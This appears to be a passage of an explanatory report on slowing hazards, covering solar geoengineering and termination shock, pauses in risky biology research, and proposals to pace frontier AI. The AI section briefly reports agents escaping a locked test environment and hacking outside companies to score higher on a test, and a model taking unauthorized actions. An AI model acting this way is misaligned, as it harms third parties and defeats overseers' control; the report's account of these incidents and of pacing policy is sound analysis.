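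That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide. In the scenario with little climate policy, countries also do little to clean their air, but many are already removing sulphur from fuels and chimneys to protect people's health. Much of the hidden warming will therefore appear whether or not they give up fossil fuels. It will also appear only once, while further carbon dioxide emissions would add warming every year. The support for early methane cuts is also not entirely independent, because Drew Shindell, a co-author of the study, chaired UNEP's 2021 assessment and helped write its 2025 report. He, too, says that carbon dioxide cuts are urgent.

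Soot is an aerosol that warms the climate rather than cooling it, because it absorbs sunlight and darkens snow. It adds about 0.38 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.16 for carbon dioxide. Cleaner diesel engines and cooking stoves would reduce the soot in the air within weeks and save many lives. The climate benefit is less certain, because the sources of soot also emit particles that cool.

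The loss of cooling aerosols is already speeding up warming. Forster and colleagues name it, alongside record greenhouse gas emissions, as a cause of the current warming rate of 0.27 °C a decade. If cleaner air removed a fifth of the cooling that Dreyfus and colleagues estimated, the world would warm by about 0.23 °C, slightly more than UNEP's full methane programme would avoid. Pollution kills millions of people a year, so keeping the air dirty is not a solution, but some researchers have proposed deliberately putting reflective particles much higher in the atmosphere.

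## Solar geoengineering and the rebound if it stops

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or a similar substance about 20 kilometres up, where it would form a thin haze of reflective particles. The particles would last about a year, far longer than the sulphur pollution that already cools the planet by accident. Volcanic eruptions have shown that such a haze cools the planet. The world was about 0.5 °C cooler the year after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991.

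### Masking warming without slowing its cause

Aerosol injection is an extreme case of slowing a hazard because, unlike a methane cut, it removes none of what causes warming. Carbon dioxide keeps building up during the spraying. The method could hold temperatures down for as long as aircraft kept spraying, but nearly all the warming it had masked would return if they stopped.

At today's warming rate of 0.27 °C a decade, masking 0.5 °C of warming would delay reaching any higher temperature by about 19 years. To hold the temperature steady, operators would have to mask another 0.27 °C every decade. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that 20 million tonnes of sulphur compounds a year would cool the world by 2 °C. Estimates of how much cooling the method can produce vary between models, according to *Tradeoffs inherent in solar geoengineering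 peak-shaving strategies* (2021).

Solar geoengineering does little to stop the oceans becoming more acidic, and it reduces rainfall more quickly than temperature. Offsetting about half the warming might therefore do less harm than offsetting all of it. The haze it creates may also lower the output of solar panels, so countries might need more of them to replace fossil fuels.

### The argument for buying time

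The physicist Alvin Weinberg argued in the 1960s that a technical fix can give a society time for slower social change. Applied to aerosol injection, the argument has six premises:

1. Warming in the coming decades will do great harm, even if governments cut emissions about as fast as they can.
2. Injection could prevent much of that harm soon after it began.
3. The programme would last only for a limited period.
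4. People would use that period to replace fossil fuels, and would cut emissions at least as much as they would have without injection.
5. They could end the programme without causing serious damage.
6. No policy without injection would do as well, and the countries affected would have a fair say.

A temporary programme is morally permissible if all six conditions hold. Philosophers who have examined the argument find the conditions on duration, emissions and exit hard to guarantee.

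Douglas MacMartin, David Keith and colleagues calculated in 2014 how long a modest programme would have to last if it only limited warming to 0.1 °C a decade. It would take 40 years with very rapid emissions cuts, 160 years with moderate cuts and about 800 years with continued high emissions. Even with rapid cuts, slower warming would give farmers and coastal cities more time to adapt, so critics are a little too harsh when they conclude that injection is easiest to justify in the case where it is least needed. With moderate cuts, though, nobody can plausibly promise to run a programme for 160 years and then close it down.

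The argument can also contradict itself by assuming that governments will cut emissions too slowly to avoid great harm, but will also manage a global cooling programme responsibly and finish cutting emissions while it runs. Clark (2023) finds that both supporters and opponents of solar geoengineering make inconsistent assumptions about how future political actors will behave.

### How fast the masked warming returns

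Researchers call the rapid warming after a large solar geoengineering programme stops "termination shock". In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models. In each, carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year while the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to offset the warming, and after 50 years they restored full sunlight. Over the next decade, the world warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as in simulations without dimming, with a range of 2.4 to 7.0 across models. The temperature gap between the two sets of simulations shrank by 63 percent every 6.3 years.

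If a programme masks M degrees of warming when it stops, the amount that returns after t years is therefore roughly

M × (1 − e^(−t/6.3))

The table applies this formula to programmes that hold the temperature flat while greenhouse gases would otherwise warm the world at today's rate.

| Length of programme | Warming masked at the end | Returns within 5 years | Returns within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
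| 10 years | 0.27 °C | 0.15 °C | 0.21 °C |
| 20 years | 0.54 °C | 0.30 °C | 0.43 °C |
| 40 years | 1.08 °C | 0.59 °C | 0.86 °C |
| 60 years | 1.62 °C | 0.89 °C | 1.29 °C |

If a 40-year solar geoengineering programme stopped while emissions continued, the world would warm by about 1.1 °C in the first ten years, four times today's rate. The continued emissions would account for 0.27 °C of that.

Suppose the programme began in 2030 at 1.5 °C of warming and stopped in 2070. The world would reach 2 °C in about 2073 instead of 2048, a delay of 25 years, but the delay would shrink to 11 years for 2.5 °C and only about two years for 3 °C. Warming would go from 1.5 to 2.5 °C in eight years instead of 37, leaving people and wildlife far less time to adapt. Temperature would quickly rejoin the path it would have followed without the programme but, unlike RSV infections after the pandemic, would not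 overshoot it.

McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated a harsher case. Greenhouse gas emissions were much higher than countries are now on course for, and injection ran from 2035 to 2060. In the first five years after injection stopped, the world warmed by about 1.5 °C, a rate of 3.0 °C a decade. Over 20 years the rate averaged 1.16 °C a decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. In many regions already short of food, the 20-year summer warming trend was more than six times the typical variation of the past century, and almost half of the land also became drier.

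One study found that the speed of the rebound depends mainly on how much greenhouse gas is in the air when injection stops. Cutting emissions during the programme is therefore also the main protection against the effects of a sudden stop.

### Backup fleets and a slow exit

The simulations show what would happen if injection stopped suddenly and for good. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) consider how likely that is and conclude that a well-designed programme could survive almost anything short of a global catastrophe. A shock would occur only if the programme was masking a lot of warming, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months.

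The haze would thin slowly. By one estimate, 92 percent would remain after a month and more than half after eight months. The oceans would delay the warming further. This would give operators at least several months to repair their equipment, or another country time to send up its own aircraft. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* puts the limit for restarting at a year or two.

Parker and Irvine argue that terrorists would struggle to destroy hundreds of aircraft at many airfields. The United States or China could lose 70 percent of its economic output and still fund the cooling alone with less than 1 percent of what remained. A government that turned against the programme could not end it, because other countries could carry on.

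A programme masking up to about 0.4 °C of warming could probably stop at once without a shock, because stopping would add only about 0.2 °C in the following decade. If temperatures rebounded at the faster rate in Jones and colleagues' models, the limit on masking would be about 0.25 °C. At today's warming rate, a programme that held the temperature flat would pass these limits after 9 to 15 years.

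A larger programme could end gradually. If the added warming were kept to 0.2 °C a decade, the phase-out would take 50 years for each degree masked. Masking another decade of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate would lengthen the phase-out by nearly ten years, so the programme would get no closer to ending until emissions fell. The alternative is to remove the carbon dioxide, but ending 1 °C of cooling without any warming would require removing about 2,200 billion tonnes, or half a century of current emissions.

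In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon objects that these safeguards depend on decades, perhaps centuries, of trust between states and companies. Spreading the work across countries may not help, because if China made the drones and Russia the nozzles, losing either supplier could stop the whole system. Duplicating everything would at least double the cost. Separate national fleets would avoid sharing parts, but McKinnon fears that they could start an arms race, in which a country might sabotage a rival's fleet to gain control of the climate.

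McKinnon also points out that states often fail to do things they can afford, such as cutting emissions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the benefits of cutting emissions are spread across the world and over centuries, while a country that restarted the spraying would protect itself from severe warming within years. The sabotage scenario is speculative too, since a failed takeover would expose the saboteur to the same warming.

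The objection about trust applies more strongly to the slow exit. One capable country can restart a fleet in a few months, but a phase-out requires every later government to follow a schedule for half a century per degree, far longer than the United States kept to its nuclear agreement with Iran.

Parker and Irvine acknowledge two further dangers. A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could end injection everywhere, and survivors would then face rapid warming as well. If no country can stop the cooling alone, the people it harms, perhaps through drought, may also be unable to stop it.

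### Whether the prospect of cooling weakens emissions cuts

Many opponents of solar geoengineering worry that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Balancing a budget or running a deficit* describes how governments could emit more carbon than their climate targets allow and use artificial cooling to appear to meet them. The warming from the extra carbon dioxide would outlast the cooling programme, a problem that also arises when methane cuts replace carbon dioxide cuts.

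The evidence on whether this would happen is limited and mostly concerns the public. In citizens' juries, where ordinary people learned about and discussed the technology, participants wanted stronger emissions cuts so that nobody would need it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, a 2025 survey experiment in the United States, asked people whether the country should invest mainly in cutting emissions, mainly in solar geoengineering, in both or in neither. Party loyalty shaped their views of the technology more than how the researchers presented it did. Neither kind of study shows what ministers or oil companies would do.

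*Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies* (Hiar, 2026) reports that a former Trump adviser presented support for solar geoengineering research as a possible temporary lifeline for fossil fuels. Critics predicted that geoengineering would be used this way, as a substitute for cutting emissions, though one adviser's pitch is not evidence of a policy.

Governments are also struggling to cut emissions without injection as an excuse. The UN climate conference in Antalya closed in November 2026 without agreeing its main decision, and the draft did not mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). This is a reason to doubt that governments would use the time gained by injection to cut emissions, though supporters can equally argue that it is why the world may need injection.

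### Costs, private ventures and bans

Parker and Irvine assumed that a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run, which matched the highest estimates in 2018. The yearly cost is about a tenth of what UNEP's full methane programme would cost. It excludes compensation for any damage and the backup fleets that make a sudden stop less likely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom McKinnon quotes, says calling injection cheap is like calling brain surgery cheap because a scalpel costs little.

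If injection were cheap, more countries could keep backup fleets, but more could also start injection without agreement. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the world's temperature. If that is because few can afford it, fewer countries could also take over after a failure.

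Solar geoengineering remains largely untested outdoors, but interest is growing. The startup Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to test its technology, and investors are betting that governments will eventually pay for cooling. Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, reports that American and European policymakers are privately considering the idea and that some mainstream environmental groups now openly support research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that states and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from the technology, while regulation lags.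 Such rivalry would make it harder to build the trust that a slow exit depends on.

Opponents want to stop solar geoengineering before anyone relies on it. Hundreds of researchers have backed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, a campaign that also calls for an end to public funding of research. According to the University of Amsterdam, researchers who examined international law concluded that it also points towards non-use.

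In the United States, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned solar geoengineering. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict it in the latest sessions, but only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*. The federation, which opposes the bans, attributes them mainly to misinformation, including the false belief that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying.

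Parker and Irvine favour studying injection closely and, if anyone ever uses it, increasing the dose slowly, so that scientists can detect harmful side effects while it is still safe to stop. Research could settle much of the uncertainty about rainfall and cooling, but it cannot establish whether governments would keep cutting emissions while injection masked the warming.

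## Research pauses in biology and what was done with them

Biologists or their funders have paused research at least four times because they feared that an organism altered in a laboratory might escape. Geneticists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and influenza researchers stopped part of their work on bird flu in 2012. In 2014 and again in 2025, the US government suspended funding for some research that could make pathogens more dangerous.

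The danger of an accident returns when the work restarts, unless people used the pause to develop rules, safeguards or knowledge that make it safer.

### The recombinant DNA letter of 1974

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance could escape and harm the public, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) recounts. The US National Academy of Sciences asked the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg for advice. In April 1974 he met with a small group of leading scientists, and they published an open letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July.

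The letter's signatories asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those with genes from animal viruses. They advised caution with a third kind and asked for no limits on other research. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed.

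Many scientists protested, but the voluntary pause, the first in the history of science, was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That can be true only of open research. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons organisation that later applied genetic engineering to pathogens.

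### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to match the safeguards for each experiment to its estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted rooms, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most of the work postponed during the seven-month pause could restart on these terms, but a few experiments remained off limits. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) followed in May.

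In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded. By then biologists had four defined levels of containment, a national advisory committee, review committees at their own institutions and a specially weakened strain of bacteria, none of which had existed for this research in July 1974.

Most of the evidence about the danger came later. In 1977 specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not realistically be turned into an epidemic pathogen. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed few special precautions. No known epidemic has come from this research. The safeguards may have helped, but since no harm followed when NIH relaxed them, the original danger was probably small.

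James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it and thought the rules unnecessary. But the pause does not seem to have held the technology back for long. Human insulin, the first drug made with it, went on sale in 1982.

The guidelines have long outlasted the fears that prompted them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them after nearly 50 years. The draft would also cover naturally occurring agents that cause human disease (NIH, 2026, table of changes).

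### What the meeting left out

Most of the decision-makers at Asilomar were scientists, and many wanted to use the technique. Journalists and a few lawyers attended, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or the towns where the work would take place. The organisers also limited the agenda to accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, which critics considered at least as important.

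The agenda also largely left out business interests, although companies would soon use the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause, and investors founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Because the NIH guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, they did not bind private companies.

The public, which had been left out of Asilomar, got a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. In July 1976, two weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council halted the riskier experiments there. A board of residents studied the question for several months and recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council agreed in February 1977. The residents reached much the same answer as the scientists had, which suggests that Asilomar could have included the public without blocking the research.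 But they too considered only laboratory safety, so their agreement does not resolve the complaint about Asilomar's narrow agenda.

### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011, a Dutch research team and an American one announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Advisers to the US government asked them to withhold details from publication, and critics asked why anyone had allowed the experiments. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers promised to stop such work for 60 days so that governments and scientists could discuss it.

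The pause lasted a year. In March 2012 the US government introduced a policy for reviewing research that others could misuse, and both teams published their results that spring and summer. The researchers ended their pause in January 2013, although those with US funding were to wait for new US rules. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government set out its new policies in two documents released on 21 February.

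By the end of the pause, US agencies had a review procedure and had almost finished special funding rules for H5N1 research. But scientists still disagreed about whether the benefits of the experiments justified the risk of an accident. The pause also did not delay the spread of what the teams had already learned, because they published it during the pause.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

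In October 2014, the US government stopped funding research expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or easier to spread. The Scientist and other outlets had reported a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories. The paused work was a type of gain-of-function research, the term biologists use for work that gives an organism new or stronger traits. Most gain-of-function research has nothing to do with pandemics.

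The government set no end date for the pause. It ordered a study of risks and benefits, then sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, and lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months. By then the US health department had a new system under which a panel reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential before the department funded them. In its first years the panel reviewed only a few projects.

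Early in the pause, experts' estimates of the danger differed widely. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had studied the 1918 pandemic, and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such influenza work in one laboratory might carry a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, replied that an accident leading to onward spread from his own laboratory should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby used accident records from many laboratories, while Fouchier gave heavy credit to his laboratory's safeguards, and the official study did not resolve the disagreement.

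The benefits are also still disputed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but no agreement on how far it has directly led to vaccines or treatments. The literature was thin, and of the 11 relevant publications that GAO's database search found, only two were research articles and seven were commentaries.

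The review system had weaknesses of its own. In 2023 GAO urged the health department to define its terms more consistently and tell the public more about how it reviewed proposals. The department had done neither by December 2025, so the public could still see little of a system meant to reassure them about dangerous research.

In May 2024 the White House issued broader rules, partly because of concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to take effect a year later, but another pause came first.

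### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to produce a new policy within 120 days. The office missed that deadline (Reason, 2025), and the policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The United States Government (2026) policy turns part of the pause into a permanent ban. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If research only might produce such an outcome, agencies may fund it once an independent body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban. The policy covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules covered only listed pathogens or those with pandemic potential.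 Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The independent body addresses a weakness in the earlier system, in which agencies did much of the screening of work they wanted to fund. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he thinks agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. For example, the policy does not define the "epistemic" risks that scientists are supposed to consider.

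According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end only when agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows until mid-January. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed no NIH guidance and described the suspended projects as paused. More than 18 months after the order, the government had a ban and a design for a review system, but NIH, its largest research funder, had not told scientists how to restart their projects.

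### Tuberculosis research on hold

The 2025 suspension heavily affected research on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. Most were looking for the genes that let the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system. The group also cited a Washington Post report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the suspension list that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

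The American Society for Microbiology complained that the stop-work orders were delaying new drugs and tests, and that they covered methods tuberculosis researchers had used safely for over 40 years. Treatment Action Group warned of lost jobs in ten states. Both groups speak for people who depend on this research, and neither estimated how long any treatment would be delayed. By late November 2026, the projects had been on hold for about 16 months, more than a quarter of a typical five-year grant.

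About half of the 40 projects still suspended in September 2026 concerned tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026). Others were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an accident with it is much less likely to start a pandemic than one with influenza. Pausing tuberculosis research therefore removes little danger and could delay treatments for a disease that still kills people.

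Earlier pauses did similar harm on a smaller scale. In 2014 MERS researchers objected that they could no longer develop the laboratory animals they needed to test vaccines. NIH had stopped 21 projects and eventually let about ten resume, including several on MERS. Suspended researchers have had no comparable relief since 2025. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, who would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit the work.

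### Why the first pause produced more

People in other fields, including some who call for a pause in AI development, often cite Asilomar as a model. The later pauses in biology show that its success depended heavily on circumstances.

| Pause | Length | Who stopped | What was new by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months; 23 to the NIH guidelines | Researchers worldwide, two kinds of experiment | Agreed safeguards; binding guidelines by 1976 |
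| Bird flu, 2012 | 12 months instead of 60 days | Leading H5N1 researchers | US review policy; funding rules a month later |
| US funding, 2014 | 38 months, with no end date | Federally funded projects on three groups of viruses | Risk study; review before funding |
| US funding, 2025 | Over 18 months so far | Federally funded projects on any pathogen | Partial ban; review system not yet working |

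In 1974 few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the central technique, signed the letter. The bird flu researchers were also a small group, but they were waiting for funding rules they did not control. The suspensions of 2014 and 2025 applied only to federal money, so companies and foreign governments could continue similar work, and nobody has measured how much of the research moved to them.

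The geneticists also asked what safeguards each kind of experiment needed, a question they could answer in a few months. They set a date for a meeting, and work could restart once the participants had agreed on the safeguards. The 2012 pause had a deadline but no firm condition for restarting, so it continued past the deadline while governments deliberated. The 2014 pause had a process but no deadline. The 2025 order had a deadline and a condition, but researchers could not meet the condition themselves and had no remedy when officials were late.

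Even a well-designed pause might not have settled the later disputes. With recombinant DNA, any danger was a side effect of work that people valued for other reasons, so better containment could satisfy both sides. In some pathogen experiments, however, researchers want to study the dangerous trait itself. Better containment lowers the chance of an accident, but people must still decide whether the knowledge is worth the remaining risk and whether to publish it.

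The scientists who paused their own work in 1974 wanted to resume it, so they had a strong reason to write the rules quickly. They also had a reason to judge the work safe too early, and outsiders had little chance to object. Officials who suspend other people's research are less tempted to restart it too soon, but they also lose much less when the rules are late.

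## Proposals to pause or pace frontier AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to do roughly what the geneticists had done in 1974. The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. Companies and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies did not stop quickly.

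More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, though ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some of those first listed said they had not. No leading company paused AI development. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched the AI company xAI. Governments did not intervene either. On the day of ITPro's report, the British government published plans for AI that promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation".

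### AI that helps to build its successors

By 2026, AI was doing much of the work of AI research. Semafor reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote 80 percent of the company's code. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier.

Measuring progress itself gives better evidence than counting code, since more code does not necessarily mean better models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to do this by studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November, it estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI's own contribution probably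 explains most of the acceleration. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already reached that threshold.

Researchers call this feedback, in which each better model can speed up work on the next, recursive self-improvement.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

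### The proposals

Pacing means slowing frontier AI progress without stopping development. The word spread through the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which staff at the leading companies published on 28 July. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder notes that they asked only for the ability to slow down, and that they disagree among themselves.

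Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement and then went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because the law may bar competitors from making some of these agreements on their own. Democratic governments would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

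*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing. The law would also stop companies from using a much more capable new model to improve later models for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The government could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

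*How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote within about a week of the July statement, offers the United States four options, from easiest to hardest. The easiest is a temporary pause, in which AI companies would use their computing power only to serve customers and leave any remainder idle. Some progress would continue, since staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently.

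Another option is to divide the compute. At least 70 percent would serve customers and 25 percent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that slipped capability research into the safety share would then pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid revealing them, which would make that work less useful.

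The government could instead let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those at least nine months old. This rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, but the delay is three to four and a half times as long.

The group would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, if governments could run it well. The limit would depend on assessors' judgment, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Because the limit is monthly, it would also allow more total risk if development took longer. Three companies at 1 percent a month would create a total risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, close to the 40 percent in the group's example. If the slowdown stretched that period to 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60 percent.

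Some groups want to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. In November researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty to impose a halt. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, ban research that brought superintelligence closer, and track AI chips to catch violations, but people could keep using existing AI.

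| Proposal | What it would slow | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least 6 months | Companies, or governments if they refused | The end of the period |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet; it asks for tools | – | – | – |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60–90 days per model at first | A government agency | The end of each wait |
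| Amodei's capability thresholds | Training or use of models above them | No fixed time | The government | Matching gains in safety and security |
| AI Futures: pause | All training of better models | Temporary | Government, with auditors | A longer-term rule taking over |
| AI Futures: compute shares | Capability research | Open-ended; the shares can change | Government, with auditors | A government decision |
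| AI Futures: older models only | AI's help with AI research | About 9 months' lag | Government, with auditors | A government decision |
| AI Futures: risk limit | Any work above the limit | While the risk is too high | Government, with outside risk assessors | Risk below the limit |
| Draft treaty | All work towards superintelligence | No fixed time | The member states | Confidence that work can continue safely |

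Amodei's thresholds, the risk limit and the treaty all depend on people agreeing that AI has become safe enough. Lifland (2026) thinks regulators cannot avoid such disputed judgments because people know so little about how to measure the risk (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, AI Futures Project). Time limits and compute shares are easier to check, but they could hold back a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

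### What companies have done so far

Companies have taken only short, voluntary steps. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July hacks, according to Fortune (2026). After incidents with its own models, Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most of that training had resumed.

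On 19 August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Outsiders learned of both pauses only because the companies chose to announce them.

Anthropic took further steps in November, including a 14-day wait after training before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), safety and security researchers may use the model immediately, and Amodei calls the company's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

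Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company wants time to improve alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run it. It is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects such as alignment.

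Anthropic can abandon these measures at any time, and it has dropped a stronger promise before. Its earlier safety policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if its safety controls were inadequate for their abilities. Firstpost reported in February 2026 that the company had removed that requirement.

### Why a 60-day wait gains less than 60 days

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. At that rate, models would improve by these amounts during each of the proposed or adopted periods:

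| Period | Share of a doubling | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days: Anthropic's wait | About an eighth | 9% |
| 6 weeks: Anthropic's postponement | Nearly two-fifths | 30% |
| 60 days: shorter legal wait | Just over half | 46% |
| 90 days: longer legal wait | About four-fifths | 77% |
| 6 months: the 2023 proposal | 1⅔ doublings | 220% |

The table shows how much models improve in each period at full speed, but the measures would prevent only part of that improvement. During a wait, researchers carry on with the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days delays the next model by

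w × (1 − 1/s) days

Suppose each new model makes research one and a half times as fast. Waiting 14 days before using a new model then delays its successor by just under 5 days, and waiting 60 days delays it by 20. If the company would have spent those days testing the model before using it anyway, the wait gains no time.

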